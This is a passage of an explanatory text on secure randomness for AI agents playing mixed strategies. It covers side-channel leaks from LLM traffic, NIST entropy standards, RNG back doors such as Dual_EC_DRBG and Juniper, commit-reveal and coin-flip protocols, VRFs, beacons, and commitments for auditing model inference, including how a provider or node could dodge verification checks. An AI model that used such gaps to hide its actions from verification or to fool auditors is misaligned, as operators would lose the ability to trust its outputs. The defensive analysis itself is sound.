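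In the stricter design described earlier, ordinary software draws and plays the move, which also keeps the draw out of the model's text. The model then can't reveal the move early, but it can't explain the move or prepare for its consequences until after it is played.

An agent that has to hold a draw over several turns needs somewhere private to store it. In the hangman study, private notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what keeping all the reasoning took. But the model may still reveal notes it can read in its replies. One of the four models, Qwen3 32B, often gave away its hidden illness. Storing the draw in software that the model can't read is safer, and a sealed commitment can later show that the agent didn't change it.

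A fixed message length hides the move better than random padding. Suppose the agent's software adds between 0 and 9 random characters to "rock", "paper" or "scissors". A message of 4 characters must be rock, one of 15 or more must be scissors, and several other lengths rule out one move. An opponent who sees only the length gains an average of 0.27 per round. If the software sends a single digit for each move instead, the opponent learns nothing from the length, and the overhead is negligible.

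Longer messages are harder to disguise. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses on versions of GPT-4o mini, using the same scale as before.

| Defense | Detection score before | Detection score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece of the reply | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth replies |
| Insert fake packets at random | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

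OpenAI and Microsoft adopted random padding after the researchers reported the problem. McDonald and Bar Or think it probably makes the attack impractical for now, but none of the defenses removes the signal. Hiding sizes alone isn't enough either. Pouryousef and colleagues ignored all packet sizes and data volumes and still identified a team's task 54 to 59 percent of the time from timing and the pattern of messages.

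A fixed schedule keeps the agent's response time from revealing its move. If the agent's software releases every move exactly ten seconds after the round begins, the delay is the same whatever the agent drew. The agent then always has to wait as long as its slowest normal reply would take. The owner also has to decide in advance what move the software plays when a reply is late. A fixed default move would be predictable, so the software should draw this move from the equilibrium odds too.

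## Whether the random number generator can be trusted

Drawing late and hiding the draw don't help if the opponent can predict the random numbers behind it. An agent's owner rarely builds a generator from scratch, relying instead on hardware and software from several suppliers. A mistake or a deliberate weakness in any part can make the output predictable even though it still looks random.

### From physical noise to usable bits

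The process starts with a noise source, such as thermal noise in a circuit or, less reliably, the timing of mouse movements. Health tests check the raw samples for signs of failure. A conditioning function, often a cryptographic hash, then condenses many flawed samples into fewer bits that are close to fair. A hash scrambles any input into a short output of fixed length. These nearly fair bits seed a cryptographic generator, which can safely expand them into as many numbers as the agent needs.

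The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers these parts in a series of documents called SP 800-90. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* measures noise by its min-entropy. If output *i* has probability *pᵢ*, this is

$$
H_{\min} = -\log_2 \max_i p_i .
$$

Min-entropy depends only on the probability of the likeliest output, which is an opponent's best guess. Suppose a faulty device returns 128 zeros half the time and a fair 128-bit string otherwise. An opponent who guesses all zeros is right half the time, so the min-entropy is only 1 bit, even though the ordinary entropy is about 65 bits, which would seem adequate for a seed. Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, defines the probability as conditional on everything the attacker knows. A device can therefore have 128 bits of min-entropy for a stranger and none for a manufacturer who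 can predict its output.

*Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) requires 384 bits of min-entropy from a noise source to seed a generator with 256-bit security. If each 8-bit sample has 5 bits of min-entropy, the device must collect 77 samples.

One health test raises an alarm when the same sample appears *C* times in a row. For a source with min-entropy *H* per sample and an acceptable false alarm rate *α*,

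$$
C = 1 + \left\lceil \frac{-\log_2 \alpha}{H} \right\rceil .
$$

With *H* = 2 and a false alarm rate of about one in a million, the cutoff is 11. The test catches a source that is stuck but can miss one that has become weak. In NIST's example, a source falls from 8 bits of entropy per sample to 4, and the test needs about a million samples to detect the drop. NIST requires health tests on the raw samples, before conditioning, because conditioning with a hash would make even a counter's output look random.

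### Why tests of the output can't find a back door

A manufacturer could sell a random number generator chip that just encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. If the cipher is sound, no efficient test can distinguish the output from real noise, but anyone with the key can compute every number. Statistical tests therefore can't rule out a back door, because they only look for patterns that can be found without the key.

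Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010), in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, acknowledge that statistical tests can't replace cryptanalysis, the study of how to break a design. Developers have often used this suite, published by NIST, as a replacement anyway. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, objects that the weakest generators easily pass it. NIST (2022) decided to revise the suite's documentation to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators.

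Passing these tests is not enough for machine learning either. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), attacked randomized smoothing, a defense against small, malicious changes to a classifier's input. The defense runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and a share *p* of the copies get that answer, a standard result guarantees that no change to the input smaller than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

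The guarantee is about 1*σ* at *p* = 0.84 and 2*σ* at *p* = 0.977, so someone who secretly made the noise milder could double it by raising *p* from the first value to the second, without making the classifier more robust. Dahiya and colleagues built two attacks that change the noise distribution, and they altered the generator in a way that NIST's tests missed at their default settings. An agent that plays a mixed strategy has the same weakness, because its guarantee also assumes that the random numbers follow a particular distribution.

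### A standard generator with a secret key

The best-known suspected back door is in Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that NIST standardized in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding together *s* copies of a point *P* gives *sP*. This is quick to compute, but no publicly known method can practically recover *s* from *P* and *sP* on the curves cryptographers use.

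The standard fixes two public points, *P* and *Q*. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe how the generator works. It keeps a secret number *sᵢ*, its state. Writing *x*(·) for a point's first coordinate, the generator computes

$$
r_i = x(s_i Q), \qquad s_{i+1} = x(s_i P).
$$

It releases the last 30 of the 32 bytes of *rᵢ* and keeps *sᵢ₊₁* as its next state. Since *P* and *Q* are on the same curve, some number *d* satisfies *P* = *dQ*. Anyone who knows *d* can recover the state from a short stretch of output:

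1. Try all 65,536 values of the two missing bytes. About half of them give a point on the curve.
2. For the correct value, that point is *R* = *sᵢQ* or its mirror image, which leads to the same result.
3. Multiply by *d*. Since *dR* = *sᵢdQ* = *sᵢP*, the first coordinate of *dR* is the next state.
4. Run the generator from each candidate state and discard those that don't match the next bytes of output.

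Ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by 23 shows why the third step works. Let *Q* = 5 and *d* = 3, so *P* = 15. If the secret state is 4, an observer sees 4 × 5 = 20. Multiplying by 3 gives 60, which leaves a remainder of 14. The generator calculates 4 × 15, which also gives 60 and leaves 14. Anyone could work out *d* from numbers this small, but on the curve the only practical way to know *d* is to have chosen the points using it.

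If an agent plays matching pennies using one output bit per round, its opponent will have seen 32 bytes of output after 256 rounds. An opponent who knew *d* could then win all 744 remaining rounds of a 1,000-round match. The opponent might not have to wait that long, because the agent's computer may use the same generator for random numbers that it sends unencrypted when setting up encrypted connections. Bernstein and colleagues report tests with substitute points whose *d* the testers knew. In all but the hardest configuration, a cluster of 16 processors recovered the generator's state from these unencrypted numbers in times ranging from about one second to three hours.

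### From the first warning to the standard's withdrawal

Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented the attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In each of their experiments, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They also said they didn't know how the designers had chosen *Q*, and so couldn't tell whether anyone knew *d*. They suggested releasing fewer bits of each number or generating a new random *Q* for each copy of the generator.

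NIST kept the algorithm, replying that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. It allowed users to generate their own points but recommended against it, and products needed the standard points to get federal certification. Bernstein and colleagues also cite an October 2004 email in which Kelsey asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the National Security Agency (NSA) had forbidden him to publicly discuss a way of generating *Q* that would have made *d* much harder to know.

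In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the algorithm the default in one of RSA's products. NIST (2014) removed the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It later made the removal final and kept the other three generators in the standard.

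Richard George, a former NSA technical director, has said that nobody took up his challenge to show that the attack works in practice with new points, but the tests with substitute points showed that it does. Nobody has publicly produced the original *d* or proved that the NSA holds it, but the memos, the payment and the resistance to a safer *Q* are strong circumstantial evidence that it does.

### One changed constant

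Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Juniper chose its own *Q* and said in 2013 that a second generator processed the output, which should have kept anyone from seeing it directly. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration, so users got raw Dual_EC_DRBG output. The main routine used a loop counter to decide when to stop, but another routine had already set that counter to its final value. The 2008 version that introduced this bug also lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, a random number that the firewalls sent unencrypted, which exposed enough output for the attack.

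In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorized code that could let an attacker decrypt private connections. To confirm the flaw, Checkoway and colleagues bought a firewall, installed a *Q* whose *d* they knew, and decrypted connections from recorded traffic.

The altered generator's output looked as random as before, so no test of the output could have exposed the change. A standard check that compares the generator's output with a known answer also failed to catch the change, because the intruder had changed the expected answer. ScreenOS had also passed federal certification with a second generator that never ran. Juniper's first fix restored its old *Q*, and the company has not explained how it chose that value.

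### Failures without an attacker

Accidents can do as much damage. In September 2006 a change to Debian, a widely used version of Linux, broke the generator in its encryption library OpenSSL. Schneier (2008), in *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux*, explains that the only input to the seed that still varied was the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program. By default it is at most 32,768, so the seed had no more than 15 bits of entropy. Luciano Bello discovered the fault, and Debian announced it in May 2008 (Weimer, 2008, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*). By the earlier bound on limited randomness, an agent that used this generator for 1,000 rounds of matching pennies would lose at least 985 coins on average to an opponent who knew its program.

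A more recent fault affected AMD's Zen 5 processors. Their RDSEED instruction returns numbers from a noise source on the chip, along with a flag that signals success or failure. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7055, October 2025* (2025) reports that the instruction could return zero too often while signaling success. AMD confirmed the fault in the 16-bit and 32-bit versions but not in the 64-bit version. Until a fix was available, it advised programmers to use the 64-bit version or treat every zero as a failure.

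If one number in ten were a false zero, an agent that showed heads on even numbers would show heads 55 percent of the time. An opponent who always bet on heads would gain 0.10 per round. Conditioning can correct a bias like this if the software's estimate of the incoming entropy is accurate, but a false success signal makes that estimate too high.

### A predictable deck and a rigged lottery

In 1999 researchers at Reliable Software Technologies broke the shuffle of an online poker program made by ASF Software, which had published its shuffling method to show that the game was fair. A deck has 52!, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷, possible orders. The program seeded its random number generator with the number of milliseconds since midnight, so it could produce at most 86.4 million of these orders. The researchers reduced the candidates to about 200,000 by matching their clock to the server's.

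A player in Texas hold'em sees two cards of its own and then three shared cards. The researchers' program shuffled a deck from each candidate seed and kept the one that put these five cards in the right places. A wrong seed has about a 1 in 312 million chance of passing this check, so a false match among 200,000 candidates is unlikely. The program then displayed everyone's hidden cards and the cards still to come. The researchers published their result, but a cheat could have used it to bet knowing every card.

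The thief in the Hot Lotto case, Eddie Tipton, was head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran draws for many US states. He added code to its random number generators that almost always behaved normally. On three dates a year, if the draw fell on a Wednesday or Saturday evening, the code replaced the unpredictable seed with one he could narrow down. A Hot Lotto ticket normally had a 1 in 10.9 million chance of winning the jackpot, but on those dates Tipton had to cover only a few hundred combinations.

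Tipton bought a winning ticket for a $16.5 million lottery jackpot in December 2010. The lottery refused to pay because the people who claimed the prize wouldn't identify the buyer, though rigged draws in other states had paid out. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to up to 25 years in prison. Tests of the generator's output on days when it wasn't rigged would have found nothing wrong.

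### Mixing several sources

An owner who can't be sure of any single source can combine several. Suppose two devices each produce a bit, and the agent shows heads if the bits are equal and tails if they differ. If one bit is fair and independent of the other, the result is fair, even if the other device always returns 0. Combining can also reduce bias when neither bit is fair. If the bits are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.6, the agent shows heads 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time.

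Barker and colleagues count sources as independent if their security boundaries don't overlap, for example because they are in separate modules. The entropy of the combined string is then the sum of the sources' entropies. Mixing sources that aren't independent can make the output more predictable. For example, if both devices return the same fair bit, mixing them makes the agent always show heads.

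The most public dispute over mixing concerned RDRAND, an instruction that returns numbers from a generator inside Intel's processors. Software can't access the raw noise the generator uses. In 2013, after the disclosures about the NSA, a petition asked Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, to stop using RDRAND. He refused, arguing that because Linux mixes RDRAND with many other inputs, such as the timing of hardware events, it adds protection even if the NSA has tampered with it.

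His argument holds if the chip's contribution is independent of the other inputs. But Linux at that time combined RDRAND's output bit by bit with the nearly finished number in the last step. Critics pointed out that a malicious processor could read the other number first and return a value that produced whatever result its designer had chosen. The developers then moved RDRAND's contribution to an earlier step, so that a hash scrambled it together with the other inputs.

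A hash makes such control harder but doesn't rule it out. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein described in 2014 how a malicious source that has access to the other inputs and contributes last can try several values and submit the one whose hash suits the attacker. If the first bit of the hash decides between heads and tails, each value has an even chance of giving heads. A device that tries four values to get heads fails only if all four give tails, so it succeeds 94 percent of the time. An accomplice who knew the planned sequence of moves would win about 0.88 per round.

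NIST recommends collecting new randomness as often as is practical, which limits the damage from a stolen seed. But each refresh gives a malicious source another chance to interfere. A source that can try a million values can fix about 20 bits of output each time. That spoils about 20 rounds of matching pennies if the agent seeds its generator once, and every round if it reseeds before each one. An owner who worries more about theft should reseed often, while one who worries more about a rigged chip should collect randomness once, from as many sources as possible.

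### What an agent's operator can check

An operator can identify the software's generator, compare its constants with the published ones, and confirm that a known seed produces the output the standard specifies. The operator should take the expected output directly from the standard, since the Juniper intruder had changed the stored copy.

Restarting a generator many times can reveal whether it has too few seeds. If it has only 32,768 equally likely seeds, 1,000 starts should produce about 15 pairs with identical output. With 128-bit seeds, a single repeat would clearly indicate a fault. Operators should also test machines copied from a saved image, because two copies that start in the same state produce the same numbers until one of them reseeds.

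NIST's guidance helps with the rest, though the series is still changing. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) announced the final document in September 2025. The generator standard dates from June 2015, as McKay (2026) noted, and NIST's *Random Number Generation Using DRBGs* (2025) invited comments for a second revision. Certification under these standards has limits because NIST assumes that the developer of a noise source has acted in good faith, and Barker and colleagues use "must" for requirements that laboratories may be unable to test.

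Examining a generator's output can't show that it is unpredictable to everyone else, except in the case of certified quantum randomness. An operator also can't rule out a hidden mode in a chip it can't inspect. On a rented server, the operator has to trust the host, who may be able to read the seed from memory.

An operator who distrusts the available devices can add their own source of randomness, such as dice. A hundred rolls of a fair die have about 258 bits of min-entropy, and NIST's design accepts such extra input when software first seeds the generator. The rolls protect against a bad noise source, but not against a compromised computer, which could send the opponent the seed or the move.

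## Proving a random choice was fair without revealing it early

Even if an agent uses a sound random number generator, other people can't check what it drew. An opponent may suspect that the agent changed its move after seeing theirs, and the owner may suspect that the model or its host chose the move instead of drawing it at random. Publishing each draw immediately would show that the agent didn't change it, but would also reveal the move to the opponent. The agent therefore has to fix its draw before play, keep it hidden, and prove afterward that it used that draw.

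An opponent who plays its own equilibrium odds doesn't need proof that the agent's draw was random, because its guaranteed payoff holds whatever odds the agent uses. Other people may need that proof, such as an owner who rents the model from a provider, or taxpayers if an agent decides whose returns to audit.

### Sealing a move with a hash

In a commit-reveal protocol, the agent first publishes a sealed form of its move, called a commitment, and opens it later. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language model services, gives a common formula:

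$$
c = \text{Hash}(m \,\|\, r).
$$

Here *m* is the message, *r* is a nonce (a random number used only once), and ‖ joins the two. Suppose the agent draws paper in rock-paper-scissors. It generates a nonce, hashes "paper" with it, and sends the opponent the result, *c*. The opponent plays rock. The agent then sends "paper" and the nonce, and the opponent hashes them to check that they give *c*.

The commitment *c* must be hiding, meaning the opponent can't learn the move from it, and binding, meaning the agent can't open it as a different move. With a 256-bit hash, a brute-force search for two openings of the same commitment takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

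Without the nonce, the opponent could hash "rock", "paper" and "scissors" and see which result matched. A four-digit nonce would leave only 30,000 candidates to try, but a random 128-bit nonce makes the search infeasible. The agent also needs a new nonce every round. If it reused one it had already revealed, the opponent would again need only three hashes.

If both players seal their moves, each commitment should include the player's name. Otherwise, in matching pennies, the player who wins when the coins match could copy the other player's commitment, wait for the other player to open it, and then send the same opening. That player would win every round without knowing its own move until the other player revealed it.

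A commitment forces the agent to settle on a move, which the chat models in the hangman study often hadn't done, but it doesn't prove that the agent drew the move at random. An agent that always plays paper passes the check every time, and the new nonces make its commitments look unrelated.

### A draw that neither side controls

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) solves this problem with a protocol for Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Blum also meant the protocol for wider use, since it forces Alice to use a random number even when she would rather choose one herself, and hides that number from Bob until she proves what it was.

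A version with hashes works for the 0.4/0.6 mix from the earlier worked example:

1. The agent picks a random number *a* from 0 to 9 and sends a commitment to it.
2. The opponent sends a number *b* from 0 to 9.
3. The agent adds the numbers and keeps the last digit. It plays row 1 if the digit is 0 to 3, and row 2 if it is 4 to 9.
4. Once the opponent has fixed its column, the agent opens the commitment. The opponent checks *a* and the row.

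If *a* is 7 and *b* is 5, the sum is 12, the last digit is 2, and the agent plays row 1. The opponent knows only *b*, and since all ten values of *a* are equally likely, it still gives row 1 a probability of 0.4. The agent couldn't choose the result either, because it had committed to 7 before it saw 5.

Each side has to choose its own number at random to protect itself. If the agent always committed to 7, the opponent could work out the row. If the opponent always sent 5, the agent could commit to any number from 5 to 8 and be sure of playing row 1.

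Other odds may need a larger range. With 256 numbers, rock would get 86 and paper and scissors 85 each. With 128-bit numbers, the imbalance is negligible. Whoever wants the proof should send *b*. If an owner distrusts the provider, for example, a number from the opponent isn't enough, because the provider and the opponent could agree on both numbers beforehand.

Blum's original protocol uses factoring instead of a hash. Bob multiplies two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product *n*. Alice picks a number *x* and sends Bob the remainder when *x*² is divided by *n*. That square has two equally common kinds of root, which anyone can tell apart with a quick calculation. Bob guesses which kind Alice picked, and whether he is right decides the toss.

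With *n* = 21, Alice might pick 2 and send 4. The roots of 4 are 2, 5, 16 and 19. 2 and 19 are one kind, and 5 and 16 are the other. Bob can't tell which kind she has, however powerful his computer is. To change her answer, Alice would need to find 5 or 16. Finding either would let her factor *n*, because they differ from 2 by 3 and 14, which each share a factor with 21. Blum considered 160 digits long enough to prevent this, but that is too short today.

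### When a player refuses to open

A player who has lost may refuse to open its commitment. Suppose unopened rounds of rock-paper-scissors don't count. An agent that chooses each move with equal probability and never opens a losing commitment then wins a third of the rounds and loses none, for an average gain of 1/3 per round.

The simplest remedy is to count a refusal as a loss. Another is a deposit, which the agent pays before the round and forfeits if it doesn't open its commitment in time. The deposit must at least equal the most the agent could save by refusing. In the worked example, the agent's worst result is −1 and an abandoned round is worth 0, so a deposit slightly above 1 is enough. But an honest agent could lose its deposit when its connection fails, and an opponent who collected the deposit would have a reason to cut the connection. Blum relied on a judge, who could examine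 the players' signed messages and order them to finish, using rules simple enough for a computer to apply.

The joint draw gives the agent an earlier chance to quit, because the agent knows its row as soon as *b* arrives. It could claim a crash and start again whenever it got row 2, which would skew its odds just as asking for a second random number does. The old commitment should therefore still apply after a crash, even a real one.

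Forfeits don't help when both sides need an answer even if one of them quits. If the honest player tosses its own coin whenever the other abandons Blum's protocol, a cheat that wants heads can quit after seeing tails. The original toss comes up heads half the time and the replacement adds another quarter, so the cheat gets heads 75 percent of the time.

More rounds of messages can reduce this advantage but not remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that every two-party protocol has an efficient cheat who can bias the honest player's coin. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, give the minimum bias for *r* rounds as

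$$
\frac{1}{8r+2}.
$$

The cheat can therefore shift the probability of heads by at least 1.2 percentage points in a 10-round protocol and 0.12 points in a 100-round protocol.

The proof considers the result that each player would announce if the other quit at a given point. Before the players exchange any messages, these fallback results are independent, so they match only by chance. By the end they always match, so the agreement must develop somewhere in between, where a cheating player can exploit it. If the cheating player's own fallback is the result it wants, it sends one more message and then quits; otherwise, it quits at once. Cleve listed 4*r* + 1 cheating strategies, nearly all of this kind, and showed that their average bias is at least 1/(8*r* + 2), so at least one of them achieves that much bias.

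Playing Blum's protocol many times and taking the majority result is a poor defense, since reducing the bias tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds. Moran and colleagues found a protocol with *r* rounds and a bias of at most 1/(4*r* − *c*) for some constant *c*, which is about twice the minimum possible bias when *r* is large. The protocol has a secret threshold round. A cheater who quits before that round has learned nothing about the result, and one who quits later can't change it.

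Cleve's limit doesn't apply to a game that ends in a forfeit, because the honest player no longer needs a coin. It also doesn't apply when most participants in a larger group are honest.

### One key for a whole match

Commit-reveal requires a new commitment every round. With a verifiable random function (VRF), the agent can instead publish one key before the match and prove every draw against it. In *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues specify several versions for general use.

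The agent keeps a secret key and publishes the matching public key. In each round, it combines the secret key with an agreed input, such as the match and round numbers, to compute a random-looking output and a proof. It uses the output to choose its action and releases the proof once the opponent has moved. The opponent then uses the public key to check the proof and recover the output.

The function allows only one valid output for each key and input, so the agent can't pick among several. The output looks random to anyone without the secret key or the proof. Releasing the proof for one round doesn't reveal the next draw, whereas releasing a generator's seed would.

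The elliptic-curve version relies on the same hard-to-reverse multiplication as the generator with the suspected back door. The secret key is a number *x*, and the public key is *Y* = *xB*, where *B* is a fixed public point. The agent hashes the input to a point *H*, computes Γ = *xH*, and hashes Γ to get its random output. It must then prove that Γ and *Y* contain the same *x* without revealing *x*. To do this, it takes a temporary secret number *k*, hashes *kB* and *kH* together with the other points to get *c*, and sends Γ, *c* and *s* = *k* + *cx*. The opponent computes

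$$
sB - cY = kB, \qquad sH - c\Gamma = kH
$$

and repeats the hash. If the agent used a different *x* in Γ, the result won't match *c*, except with negligible probability.

An agent's owner could still cheat before the match by generating many keys and publishing a favorable one. To get heads in all of the first ten rounds of matching pennies, the owner would need to try about 1,000 keys. To prevent this, each input can include a number that the opponent sends after seeing the public key. Goldberg and colleagues' elliptic-curve version then gives unpredictable outputs even if the owner chose the key dishonestly, provided the opponent validates the key. They forbid using the RSA-based version when the key's creator might cheat.

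*Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. Someone who influences the input can try many candidates and submit the best one. The key holder can also help that person predict the result, so the key needs as much protection as a seed.

### Public beacons

A randomness beacon broadcasts new random numbers for everyone to use. The first version of NIST's beacon posted 512 bits every 60 seconds. Each value carried a signature, a timestamp and the hash of the previous value, so not even NIST could alter an old value unnoticed.

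drand, a beacon that several organizations run together, doesn't rely on a single operator. According to drand's *Cryptography*, the members create a joint signing key that none of them knows in full, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign each round's message. The random number is a hash of the signature. Smaller groups can't predict it, and no group can choose between results, because each message has only one valid signature. In drand (2023), the organization announced a network that publishes a number every three seconds.

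Beacons suit public lotteries and audits. A tax authority can announce which future value it will use and how that value will select returns, and anyone can repeat the calculation afterward. But a published value can't keep an agent's move secret, because if the agent's public rule turned the latest value into rock, paper or scissors, the opponent could compute the move too. NIST likewise warns against using beacon values as secret keys.

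A beacon can still supply *b* in the joint draw. The agent commits to *a* at 11:59 and agrees to use the noon value as *b*. After noon, the agent knows its move, but the opponent doesn't because *a* is still secret. Using a beacon also prevents the opponent from colluding with the agent's provider to choose *b*. But an operator who knows the noon value early could help the agent choose *a*. NIST's draft of version 2 of its beacon format has each value commit to the randomness in the next, so the operator must generate that randomness at least one step ahead. With drand, the minimum number of members needed to produce a value would have to collude to learn it early.

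### Certified quantum randomness

Commitments and joint draws prove that nobody controlled the result, provided at least one participant chose its number at random. They don't prove that any device produced real randomness. Niroula explains in *certified randomness* that anyone can get random numbers from dice, but proving to a skeptic that the numbers are random is harder. Two experiments published in *Nature* in 2025 used quantum physics to provide such proof.

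In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) got random bits over the internet from a quantum computer they didn't have to trust. They sent random programs, called circuits, to a 56-qubit machine made by Quantinuum. Each circuit makes some outputs more likely than others, and a working quantum computer tends to return those. An ordinary computer can imitate this only by simulating the circuit, which would have taken about 100 seconds on all of Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. The quantum computer answered in 2.15 seconds on average.

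They collected 30,010 outputs and used supercomputers to check 1,522 of them. If *p*(*xᵢ*) is the calculated probability of output *xᵢ*, the score for *m* checked outputs is

$$
\frac{2^{56}}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(x_i)-1 .
$$

A perfect quantum computer scores about 1, and outputs unrelated to the circuits score about 0. The threshold was 0.3, and the machine scored 0.32. From this score and the response times, Liu and colleagues certified 71,313 bits of entropy. The calculation allows for a dishonest server with a perfect quantum computer and four times Frontier's computing power. Such a server could have faked most outputs but would have had to produce at least 1,297 honestly.

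At about one bit per second, 1,000 rounds of matching pennies would take about 17 minutes, plus the checking. The checked circuits alone amount to about 42 hours of work for the Frontier supercomputer. The certificate also assumes that a cheating server either runs the quantum computer or simulates the circuits by the best known methods. Liu and colleagues say that the rate and the assumptions rule out immediate use in production. The certificate shows that nobody knew the bits beforehand, but the server sees its raw outputs as it produces them, so the method is less good at keeping a move secret than at proving the bits are new.

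The other experiment is a public beacon called CURBy, which NIST runs with the University of Colorado. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how it sends pairs of entangled photons to two stations about 110 meters apart. Each station chooses how to measure its photon while the photon is in flight, and records the result before a signal traveling at the speed of light could reveal the other station's choice. If the results are correlated strongly enough, nobody could have determined them all in advance. This conclusion holds however the photon source works, but it assumes that no signal travels faster than light, that the measurement choices are independent of the devices, and that the clocks, distance measurements and recording equipment are reliable.

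The experiment makes 15 million measurements in about a minute. If they contain at least 820 bits of min-entropy, software condenses them into 512 nearly fair bits. Over the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded. That is about 186 successes a day, or 1.1 bits per second. Kavuri and colleagues limit the error, a measure of how far the bits could be from perfectly random, to 2⁻⁶⁴.

CURBy also includes a joint draw. NIST publishes a hash of the measurements, the university commits to using drand's next value, and the software then combines the measurements with that value. The participants record every step in linked chains of hashes, so none of them can change its part without the others noticing. The final bits are public, so an agent could use them as *b* but not as its secret move.

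Yeoh and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to check the circuit method. The latest block of a public blockchain determines the circuits, and the quantum computer has to post its answer before the next block appears. A checker must use the first valid answer after an agreed time, so nobody can run the protocol several times and keep the best result. The method can also produce outcomes with unequal probabilities, such as 0.4 and 0.6.

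### Signed draws and checks on AI systems

Attested hardware offers a proof that takes less computation, but people have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. The chip signs the program's output together with a hash of its code, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Some recent graphics processors have similar protection, so a whole language model can run this way.

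An owner could publish the code that draws the agent's move, run it in the chip's protected area and have the chip sign a commitment to the move. Once the agent opens the commitment, the opponent can check that the published code produced the move. But an owner who learns the move before playing could restart the program until it drew a better one. To prevent this, the program can compute the draw from a key stored inside the chip and a number from the opponent, so that every restart gives the same move. The signature can be trusted only if the chip is secure. In 2018 researchers showed that an attack called Foreshadow could extract signing keys from Intel processors, which would let an attacker forge these signatures.

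AI researchers have used commitments mainly to check that a provider ran a model correctly. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to its intermediate results before it learns which parts of the computation it must prove. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this test catches a single faulty part with probability 3/161, or about 2 percent. If the provider repeated the fault in 100 separately sampled runs, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 85 percent.

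*VeriLLM* (2025) spreads a model over several computers. Each posts a commitment to its results, and a hash of all the commitments determines which results to check. Its proof that nobody can predict the checks assumes that nobody computes this hash early. If the computers can see each other's commitments as they arrive, the last computer to commit could try several commitments and post one that avoids a check. Adding a beacon value published after the last commitment would prevent this.

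*EigenAI* (2026) is closer to the agent's problem because it is meant for agents such as AI traders and judges of prediction markets. It makes a model's output reproducible so that others can detect any deviation, and backs this with collateral in the cryptocurrency ether. In a contest, it would have the same two weaknesses as the seed-sharing checks described earlier: anyone who sees the seed early can work out the move, and the operator may have picked a convenient seed. Drawing the seed jointly and revealing it only after the opponent has moved would fix both problems.
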